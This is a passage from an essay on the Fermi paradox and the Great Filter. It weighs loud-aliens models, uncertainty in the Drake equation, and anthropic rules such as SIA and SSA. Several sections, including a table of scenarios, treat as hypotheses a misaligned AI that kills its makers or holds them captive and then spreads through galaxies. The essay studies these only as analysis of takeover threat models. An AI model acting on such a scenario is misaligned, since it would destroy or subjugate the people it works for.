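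Hanson's older paper gives a reason to doubt that quiet expansion would stay quiet. Among many probes with slightly different designs, those that used more local resources would make more copies and come to outnumber the restrained ones. Ivliev's checks on copying are meant to prevent this, but they would have to work for millions of years across thousands of stars. Ellen and Landry think no system could control its own parts that well even on a single planet, so someone who accepts their theory cannot easily rely on quiet probes to explain the silence.

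### Expansion near the speed of light

An AI could also be conspicuous and still give us almost no time to see it. A commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that if an expanding AI moves at nearly the speed of light, its machines arrive soon after the first light from its expansion. For an AI that starts at distance *d* and moves at speed *v*,

warning time = *d* / *v* − *d* / *c*

where *c* is now the speed of light. An AI that set out from the far side of the galaxy, 100,000 light-years away, at 99.9% of light speed would give about 100 years' warning. At half the speed of light, the warning would be 100,000 years. A young civilization is therefore unlikely to find itself in the short period when a very fast AI is visible and has not yet arrived. Most would see an empty sky right up to the end.

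Other commenters doubted that a probe could survive collisions with dust at such speeds, or slow down at its destination. Carl Shulman raised an objection that would apply even if the engineering worked. If intelligent life were common and expanded this fast, the galaxy would have filled up long ago. A few civilizations would have arisen under empty skies early on, and hardly any new ones could have appeared since, because machines would already occupy their planets. Nearly all civilizations with empty skies would therefore live much earlier than we do. Speed explains why we would not see an AI coming, but not why none came during the billions of years before humans evolved.

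The commenter accepted part of this and asked whether humans really are late. Hanson and three colleagues later argued in detail that we are early.

### Loud aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, divide civilizations into loud and quiet. Loud civilizations expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet ones lack at least one of these traits.

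Their argument that humans appeared early starts from "hard steps," evolutionary changes so improbable that each would usually take far longer than a planet remains habitable. If life has to complete *n* of them, the chance that it finishes within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. They estimate *n* from Earth's history and take six as a middle value. A planet that stays habitable twice as long then has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance of producing a civilization. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long, so most civilizations should appear in the distant future around small, long-lived stars. Unless such stars are almost entirely unsuitable for life, humans have appeared surprisingly early.

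Loud aliens would explain this by setting a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, nobody else can evolve on an empty planet under an empty sky, so anyone who finds themselves in our situation must have arrived before then. The model has three unknowns:

- **The number of hard steps** comes from the timing of events on Earth.
- **The birth rate of loud civilizations** comes from today's date, on the assumption that we live at a typical time for one to begin.
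- **Their speed** comes from the fact that we see none. If they were slow, some of the regions they control would look enormous in our sky. If they move at more than about three-quarters of light speed, then wherever people could have seen them coming, they have usually arrived already.

Hanson and colleagues argue that our date can be used even if humans never become loud. They compare this to judging a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, which works even if you stay on the ground.

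With these inputs, loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

This answers Shulman's objection only if expanding AIs are both fast and very rare, with fewer than one for every 100,000 galaxies. The sky can then be empty even though they exist. The model works the same way whether a loud civilization consists of living beings, an aligned AI or a machine that killed its makers. All of them could be such machines, so the model is compatible with makers usually perishing, but it gives AI no role in keeping our own galaxy silent.

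It also makes Garrett's account hard to accept. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, and a quiet one typically lasts a million years, the chance of a quiet civilization turning loud must be below about one in 10,000 for even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. For one to be active in the galaxy now, the chance must be below about one in 10 million. Garrett's civilizations last only a century or two, so for one or two to be active now, far more must have come and gone, and the chance would have to be thousands of times smaller again. A civilization whose AI killed it and then spread would count as having turned loud. So if the galaxy has regularly produced civilizations like ours, AI must almost never kill its makers and then spread.

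The model's weakest inputs are its assumptions about small stars and about when humans appeared. Planets around small stars often keep one side permanently facing the star and are exposed to violent flares. If life cannot survive these conditions, humans are much less early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life can arise only by a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds might avoid most of these problems. Ivliev objects to another assumption, that expanding civilizations always look different from empty space. If they don't, our failure to see them is weaker evidence about where they are.

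### An empty sky without a late filter

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue against the assumption, shared by every explanation so far except rare life, that the silence needs a special explanation. In their view, the paradox comes from putting a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation as if it were certain.

They illustrate this with a simplified galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. If every factor equals its middle value, 0.1, the product is one in a billion, and we would expect 100 civilizations. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor can take any value in its range with equal probability, the chance of an empty galaxy is more than 21%, because several factors may be small together.

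Real uncertainty is much wider, especially about how life begins. Nobody knows what volume of suitable chemicals a young planet has, or how often such chemicals form something that can evolve. Sandberg and colleagues represent the rate at which life appears with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. They center it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a high figure that makes their case harder to prove. The model's average is 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but that average comes from a few very optimistic possibilities. The model still gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

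A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgment, and a biologist might think it too large. To test how much their result depends on it, Sandberg and colleagues used a separate method that draws each term at random from other scientists' published estimates. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, which is still far too high for an otherwise empty galaxy to be a paradox.

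Another possible objection, that life seems to start easily because it appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years, rests on weak evidence. Hanson's 1998 paper explains why with an example in which someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the person almost always fails. In the rare successes, the last two locks take about a quarter of an hour each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, observers exist only on planets where every step happened in time, so a quick start to life on such a planet reveals little about how difficult that step was.

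The silence should then change our beliefs most where we were least certain. Sandberg and colleagues compare several ways of interpreting it, from the failure to hear signals from nearby stars to the absence of any galactic settlement. Depending on the interpretation, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. The median estimate for how often life arises falls by a factor of seven to 10³⁷, while the median lifespan of a civilization falls by at most a factor of two. They conclude that the filter is probably behind us, and that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humans will soon go extinct.

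A simplified calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose you start with a 40% chance that no civilization has arisen near enough for us to notice, and a 60% chance that thousands have. If thousands have, only an almost perfect late filter could have kept the sky empty, and you give such a filter a 1% chance of existing. After you see the empty sky, the chance that a late filter is responsible is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 1.5%

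Someone who initially gave an almost perfect late filter a 20% chance would raise that to 23% after taking the silence into account. People who take AI seriously as a filter therefore need a reason other than the silence to think that it stops almost every civilization and leaves nothing behind, because rare life explains the silence just as well.

Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would fail if scientists could narrow the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that an intelligent species ever becomes detectable turned out to be as uncertain as the origin of life. Discovering that life arose independently on Mars or a moon of Saturn would do much to narrow the uncertainty about the past steps. It would show that life starts easily, so more of the filter would have to lie in the later steps, some of which are still ahead of us.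 Even then, AI would be a good candidate for the filter only if it reliably died, stayed at home or remained hidden after destroying its makers.

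## What our own existence implies about other civilizations

Rare life and a late filter would each explain why we see no other civilizations, but a late filter implies far more observers in our position. Some philosophers and astronomers therefore treat our existence as evidence about which explanation is right. The best-known version of this argument favors a late filter, so it bears directly on the fifth step.

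### Two rules for learning from your own existence

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while you are asleep. If it lands heads, one person wakes up, in room 1. If it lands tails, ten people wake up, in rooms 1 to 10. You wake up and cannot see your room number. How likely is tails?

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you weight each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in your situation if it were true. That number is ten for tails and one for heads, so the chance of tails is 10/11, or about 91%. Under the main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Someone would wake up either way, so the chance of tails stays at 50%.

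You then see that you are in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a one-in-ten chance if it landed tails, so your odds on heads should rise tenfold. The chance of tails falls back to 50% under SIA and to about 9% under SSA.

Applying SSA to birth order instead of room numbers leads to the doomsday argument. According to this argument, humanity will probably end fairly soon, because we are among the first hundred billion or so humans, which would be a surprising coincidence if trillions more were to come. Under SIA, the two shifts cancel, as they did in the example, so our early birth gives us no evidence about how long humanity will last.

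### Grace's three worlds

The Great Filter brings the danger back for people who accept SIA, as Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, was the first to argue. Hanson retells the argument in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds, each containing three planets:

- In world 1, the filter comes before life. Only one planet gets past it and reaches our stage.
- In world 2, the filter comes between simple life and intelligence. All three planets have life, but only one reaches our stage.
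- In world 3, the filter comes between our stage and the settlement of space. All three planets reach our stage.

Suppose the three worlds are equally likely to begin with. They contain five civilizations at our stage, three of them in world 3, so under SIA the chance of a late filter rises from 33% to 60%. With a million planets in each world instead of three, it would rise to 99.9998%. Grace used few planets and a single filter step only to keep the example simple.

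SIA can change a realistic estimate just as much. Suppose someone has already accounted for the empty sky and gives a late filter a 1.5% chance, with rare life as the only alternative. If a late filter would mean 5,000 civilizations at our stage in our region and rare life would mean only ours, SIA raises the 1.5% to about 99%. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's conclusion that the empty sky is little evidence about our future therefore depends on not using SIA.

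Our existence favors a late filter over an early one, even though we know that we are on Earth and that nobody elsewhere could have our exact experiences. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* first argued that these facts make other civilizations irrelevant, then withdrew the objection. Suppose an early filter leaves life on one planet in four, and a late filter leaves it on all four. The chance that Earth has anyone on it is then one in four with an early filter and 100% with a late one, so our presence here favors the late filter by four to one.

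Grace later argued, in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that SSA generally also leads people to expect more of the filter ahead. How much more depends on the reference class, the set of observers from which you imagine yourself as a random draw. To illustrate this with the three worlds, assume that each planet has the same number of observers at each stage, except that a civilization that settles space has 1,000 times as many.

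| Rule and reference class | Chance of a late filter |
|---|---|
| SSA, only people at our stage | 33% |
| SSA, people at our stage and simpler creatures | 40% |
| SIA | 60% |
| SSA, people at our stage and settlers of space | 99.8% |

The last row applies the doomsday argument to many planets at once. SIA cancels that argument when we know how many people came before us and are unsure only about how many will follow. With the filter, as Grace argues in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, we are also unsure how many civilizations are at our stage of development. SIA favors worlds with more of them, which strengthens the case for a late filter.

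### How SIA lowers the chance of expansion

Three worlds cannot show how far a realistic set of beliefs should move. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, work this out for a universe in which some civilizations spread from galaxy to galaxy. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations reach our stage, *q* the share of them that go on to expand, and *v* the speed at which they do so. A civilization like ours can appear only where no expanding one has already arrived, so the number in our position today is proportional to

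γ × exp(−γ × *q* × *v*³ × *s*)

where *s* is a constant that depends on when planets formed and how space has expanded. The first γ is there because more civilizations arise when the rate is higher. The exponential is the share of space that is still empty.

Under SIA, we multiply the prior probability of each combination of γ, *q* and *v* by this number. The value of γ is uncertain by a hundred orders of magnitude or more, so Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. That makes the prior density of γ proportional to 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Adding up what remains over all values of γ gives 1 / (*q* × *v*³ × *s*), and so

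P(*q*) → P(*q*) / *q*

with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The reason is crowding. If *q* is half as large, civilizations can arise twice as often before expanding ones fill the available space, so twice as many can find themselves where we are.

Suppose you think *q*, the chance that a civilization at our stage expands, is either 0.5 or 0.01, with equal odds. Dividing each value's probability by *q* gives weights of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The probability of the low value rises to 50/51, or about 98%, and the expected value of *q* falls from about 0.26 to about 0.02, without any new astronomical evidence.

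The size of the shift depends on whether someone took very low values seriously beforehand. Someone who thought 0.3 and 0.6 equally likely would lower their average estimate only from 0.45 to 0.40, and someone certain of a single value would not change their estimate at all.

Finding no expanding civilizations in a search of the sky would not change the new estimate of *q*. The number we should expect to see depends on γ × *q*, so an empty survey would show only that this product is small. There could be many civilizations that rarely expand or a few that often do.

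The same formula divides the probability of each speed by *v*³. If 10% and 90% of the speed of light start out equally likely, the slower speed ends up with a probability of 99.9%. Olson and Ord regard this as a test of SIA. They predict that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to another star at a fifth of the speed of light, will run into frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds come to look practical, something is wrong with their cosmology or with SIA, and the gloomy estimate of *q* also loses its support.

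### What the shift means for survival

A low *q* need not mean that civilizations die, because they might instead give up the technology or decide to stay at home. Olson and Ord conclude that causes like these could not account for the entire shift.

To see why, let *q*₁ be the chance that a civilization survives until it is able to expand, and *q*₂ the chance that it then does so, so that *q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂. If your beliefs about the two are independent, the calculation divides the probability you give each possible value of *q*₁ by that value, and does the same for *q*₂. Suppose you think *q*₁ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. After the shift, the low value has a 90% chance, and the expected chance of survival falls from 50% to 18%. This fall occurs even if you think most survivors never expand. The same reasoning applies to any independent danger that every civilization has to survive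 before it can expand.

If humanity began to expand, the shift would reverse. We would multiply the probability of each *q* by *q* itself, because expansion is more likely when *q* is high. This exactly undoes the earlier division, so the example returns to even odds and an expected *q* of 0.26. Olson and Ord call the day this happens "E-Day" and note that it would come too late to guide us. A civilization that got past only the first danger could restore its old estimate of *q*₁, but it would still have reason for pessimism about *q*₂.

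### Why this is not a forecast of death by AI

Olson and Ord's *q* measures whether a civilization leads to expansion, no matter who or what expands. A misaligned AI that kills its makers and then spreads between galaxies counts toward *q* as much as human settlers would, and so does an AI that keeps its makers in comfortable captivity while it spreads. SIA therefore makes all of these outcomes less likely, for the same reason that an expanding AI cannot be the Great Filter. If an AI would expand without its makers, their survival is not one of the factors multiplied to give *q*.

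Three possible worlds show how much this matters. In each, every civilization at our stage builds superintelligence.

| What usually happens | Share killed by AI | *q* | Chance before SIA | Chance after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills its makers and expands; the rest survive and expand | 90% | 1 | 33% | 1% |
| AI kills its makers, then stays put or perishes | 98% | 0.02 | 33% | 49.5% |
| The makers survive and stay at home | 0% | 0.02 | 33% | 49.5% |

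In the last two worlds, the remaining 2% survive and expand. Applying SIA makes expansion far less likely. It also lowers the overall chance that a civilization's AI kills it from about 63% to about 49%, because SIA nearly rules out the world in which killer AIs spread.

Someone who considered the third world very unlikely would get a different result. Almost all the probability would move to AIs that kill but don't expand, and the danger would rise slightly. So the argument supports AI as a late filter only for people who already have reason to think a deadly AI would stay in its home system or die out, despite its drive to acquire resources.

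A civilization could also do well without expanding. It might use superintelligence to end disease and then lose interest in settling other star systems. One reader of Stuart Armstrong's *SIA won't doom you* complained that people kept calling the argument "doomsday" when it concerns only a failure to make progress toward a galactic civilization. Another replied that a species confined to its planet for many thousands of years would probably go extinct anyway. That is plausible for humans with today's technology, but much less so for a civilization protected by an aligned superintelligence.

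### How much depends on the starting beliefs

The calculation divides by *q* because it gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of γ. If it gave equal weight to every value of γ instead, high rates would have most of the weight, and it would divide by *q*² and put the probability of the low value in the first example at 99.96%. If we learned that civilizations are so rare that they could not have filled much of the universe even if all of them expanded, there would be no crowding and our estimate of *q* would not change. Better knowledge of how life begins could therefore greatly weaken the argument.

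Armstrong makes this point more generally. He imagines two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. If all four start with a 25% chance, SIA doubles the odds of the two crowded worlds. One of these has an early filter and the other a late one, so the chance of a late filter stays at 50%. With other starting odds, SIA can even improve our outlook by making an early filter more likely. In one of his examples, the chance of an early filter rises from 10% to about 12%.

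Grace replied that these examples work by making the early-filter worlds larger. If two worlds are the same size, the one with the late filter has more civilizations like ours, and an early filter gives no reason to expect a bigger universe. This seems right, but Armstrong answered that SIA also makes some worlds with no filter at all more probable. Life might take several billion years to start wherever it arises, so that the galaxy is now full of civilizations at about our level and none has had time to spread. He considered such a world very improbable and expected that, after all the possibilities were worked through, SIA would raise the chance of doom a little.

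Armstrong also objected that the argument ignores time. A civilization that arose 2,000 years after its galaxy formed and saw no aliens would have no reason to suspect a filter, since it would probably be the first. One that arose after a trillion years and saw none would have overwhelming evidence of a filter. We should therefore compare ourselves only with civilizations that arise at about the same time as us. Olson and Ord count only civilizations that appear 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and the shift remains.

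### The price of accepting SIA

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. Before the physicists can run a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. Grace argues in the same way, drawing a confident conclusion about distant planets from our own existence.

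Matthew Adelstein defends SIA in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), partly by showing that its rivals have stranger consequences. In a case that also comes from Bostrom, Adam and Eve are the only people and know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, they would be extremely unlikely to find themselves among the first two of ten billion people. So even if the deer's initial chance of coming was one in a thousand, they should now expect it to come, with odds of about five million to one in favor. Under SIA, the chance stays at one in a thousand.

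Adelstein adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, so even someone who accepts it should let the physicists run their experiment. For the same reason, someone who accepts SIA should not be certain that the filter is late. He also doubts that SIA predicts doom, because it favors an infinite universe, which would contain infinitely many people at our stage whether the filter is early or late. This argument may be hasty, because one can still compare how many civilizations of each kind a given volume of space contains, and philosophers disagree on how to handle infinite populations.

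A recent proposal avoids the presumptuous conclusion by using both facts at once, that you exist and that you are one particular observer among all those who do. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that a larger population makes it more likely that someone exactly like you exists, but makes it less likely, by the same factor, that a random draw would pick you. What is left is only the chance that the universe contains any observers. If it has *N* suitable sites and observers arise at each with probability *p*, the weight for each value of *p* is

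1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With a million sites, SIA favors a *p* of one in ten over a *p* of one in 100,000 by a factor of 10,000. If we consider only the fact that someone exists, the two values are almost equally well supported, because both make that fact nearly certain. Our existence then counts only against values so low that the universe would probably have been empty. A *p* of one in a billion, for instance, gets about a thousandth of the weight of either value.

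If Brewer and colleagues are right, our existence is no reason to think that civilizations are common, so Grace's argument loses support that it relies on. However, their rule brings back the ordinary doomsday argument, in which our birth rank favors a total of 200 billion humans over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000. They consider this factor modest and think strong evidence about the future could outweigh it.

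### Whether we are simulated

Under SIA, every observer in our situation counts, and a civilization that filled thousands of galaxies could create an enormous number of such observers by simulating societies like ours in detail. Commenters on *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* point out that Shulman and Bostrom think this changes the conclusion of Grace's argument.

Suppose such a civilization would simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent position as would really exist in a universe where most civilizations fail. Even if the chance that anyone could and would run these simulations were only one in a million, SIA would favor a universe with them by about a million to one. On this view, SIA implies that some civilizations expand and that we are living in a simulation run by one of them. It no longer gives a strong reason to expect a late filter in the real universe.

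One reply is to consider only the case where we are not simulated. Simulated people then no longer count, and the original argument applies in full. This case matters in practice because our choices probably have much larger effects if our world is real. The other reply is that being simulated is hardly reassuring. Simulating one planet takes far less computing power than simulating a civilization that spans galaxies, so most simulations of people like us would probably stop before those people reached other stars.

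Anyone who rejects the simulation conclusion as absurd also has to explain why SIA should be trusted about the filter. Both conclusions come from SIA, which supports the simulation conclusion more strongly because it involves far more observers.

### When the rules disagree

Grace thought we could raise our estimate of future filters without settling which rule is correct. Both rules often support a higher estimate, but they give very different probabilities that other civilizations exist. Both can be applied to the same model, with uncertain values for how hard evolution is, which planets are habitable, what share of civilizations expand and how fast they do so. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is then below 0.1% for both optimistic and pessimistic starting beliefs. Under SSA, it is between 64% and 95%, depending on the starting beliefs and the reference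 class.

In the kind of universe SIA favors, about 2.5% of civilizations at our stage expand, and they already control around a fifth of the observable universe. The other 97.5% never expand, for one reason or another. Under SSA, there may be no other civilizations for the fifth step to apply to. That answer depends heavily on which planets can support advanced life. Someone certain that planets around small, long-lived stars can do so should conclude, even under SSA, that expanding civilizations will probably reach our part of space one day.

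SIA does not favor a universe in which no civilization or AI spreads into space. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) models self-spreading machinery that makes each galaxy it reaches unable to produce new observers, and assumes that such machinery arises in proportion to the number of civilizations. Observers are few if civilizations are too rare, and also if civilizations are so common that the machinery fills space before most observers can appear. The number of observers is greatest when the machinery has filled about 63% of the universe. On this reasoning, machines that perish with their makers might be typical, but a fair number of AIs or their makers do spread. Kipping adds that under SSA we can infer very little from our existence about how full the universe is, because even a universe that is 99.9% full has empty regions, and any observers like us will be in them.

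Under SSA, what our being human implies about AI also depends on whether thinking machines belong to the reference class. If they do, an AI that killed its makers and filled galaxies with machine minds would make people like us a tiny minority, so our being human is evidence against that future. If they don't, the same AI would prevent the vast human population that would have made us unusually early, so our being human is evidence for that future. Brewer and colleagues argue that a reference class must be at least as wide as the question being asked. By that standard, anyone asking how likely a future full of machines is would have to count the machines.
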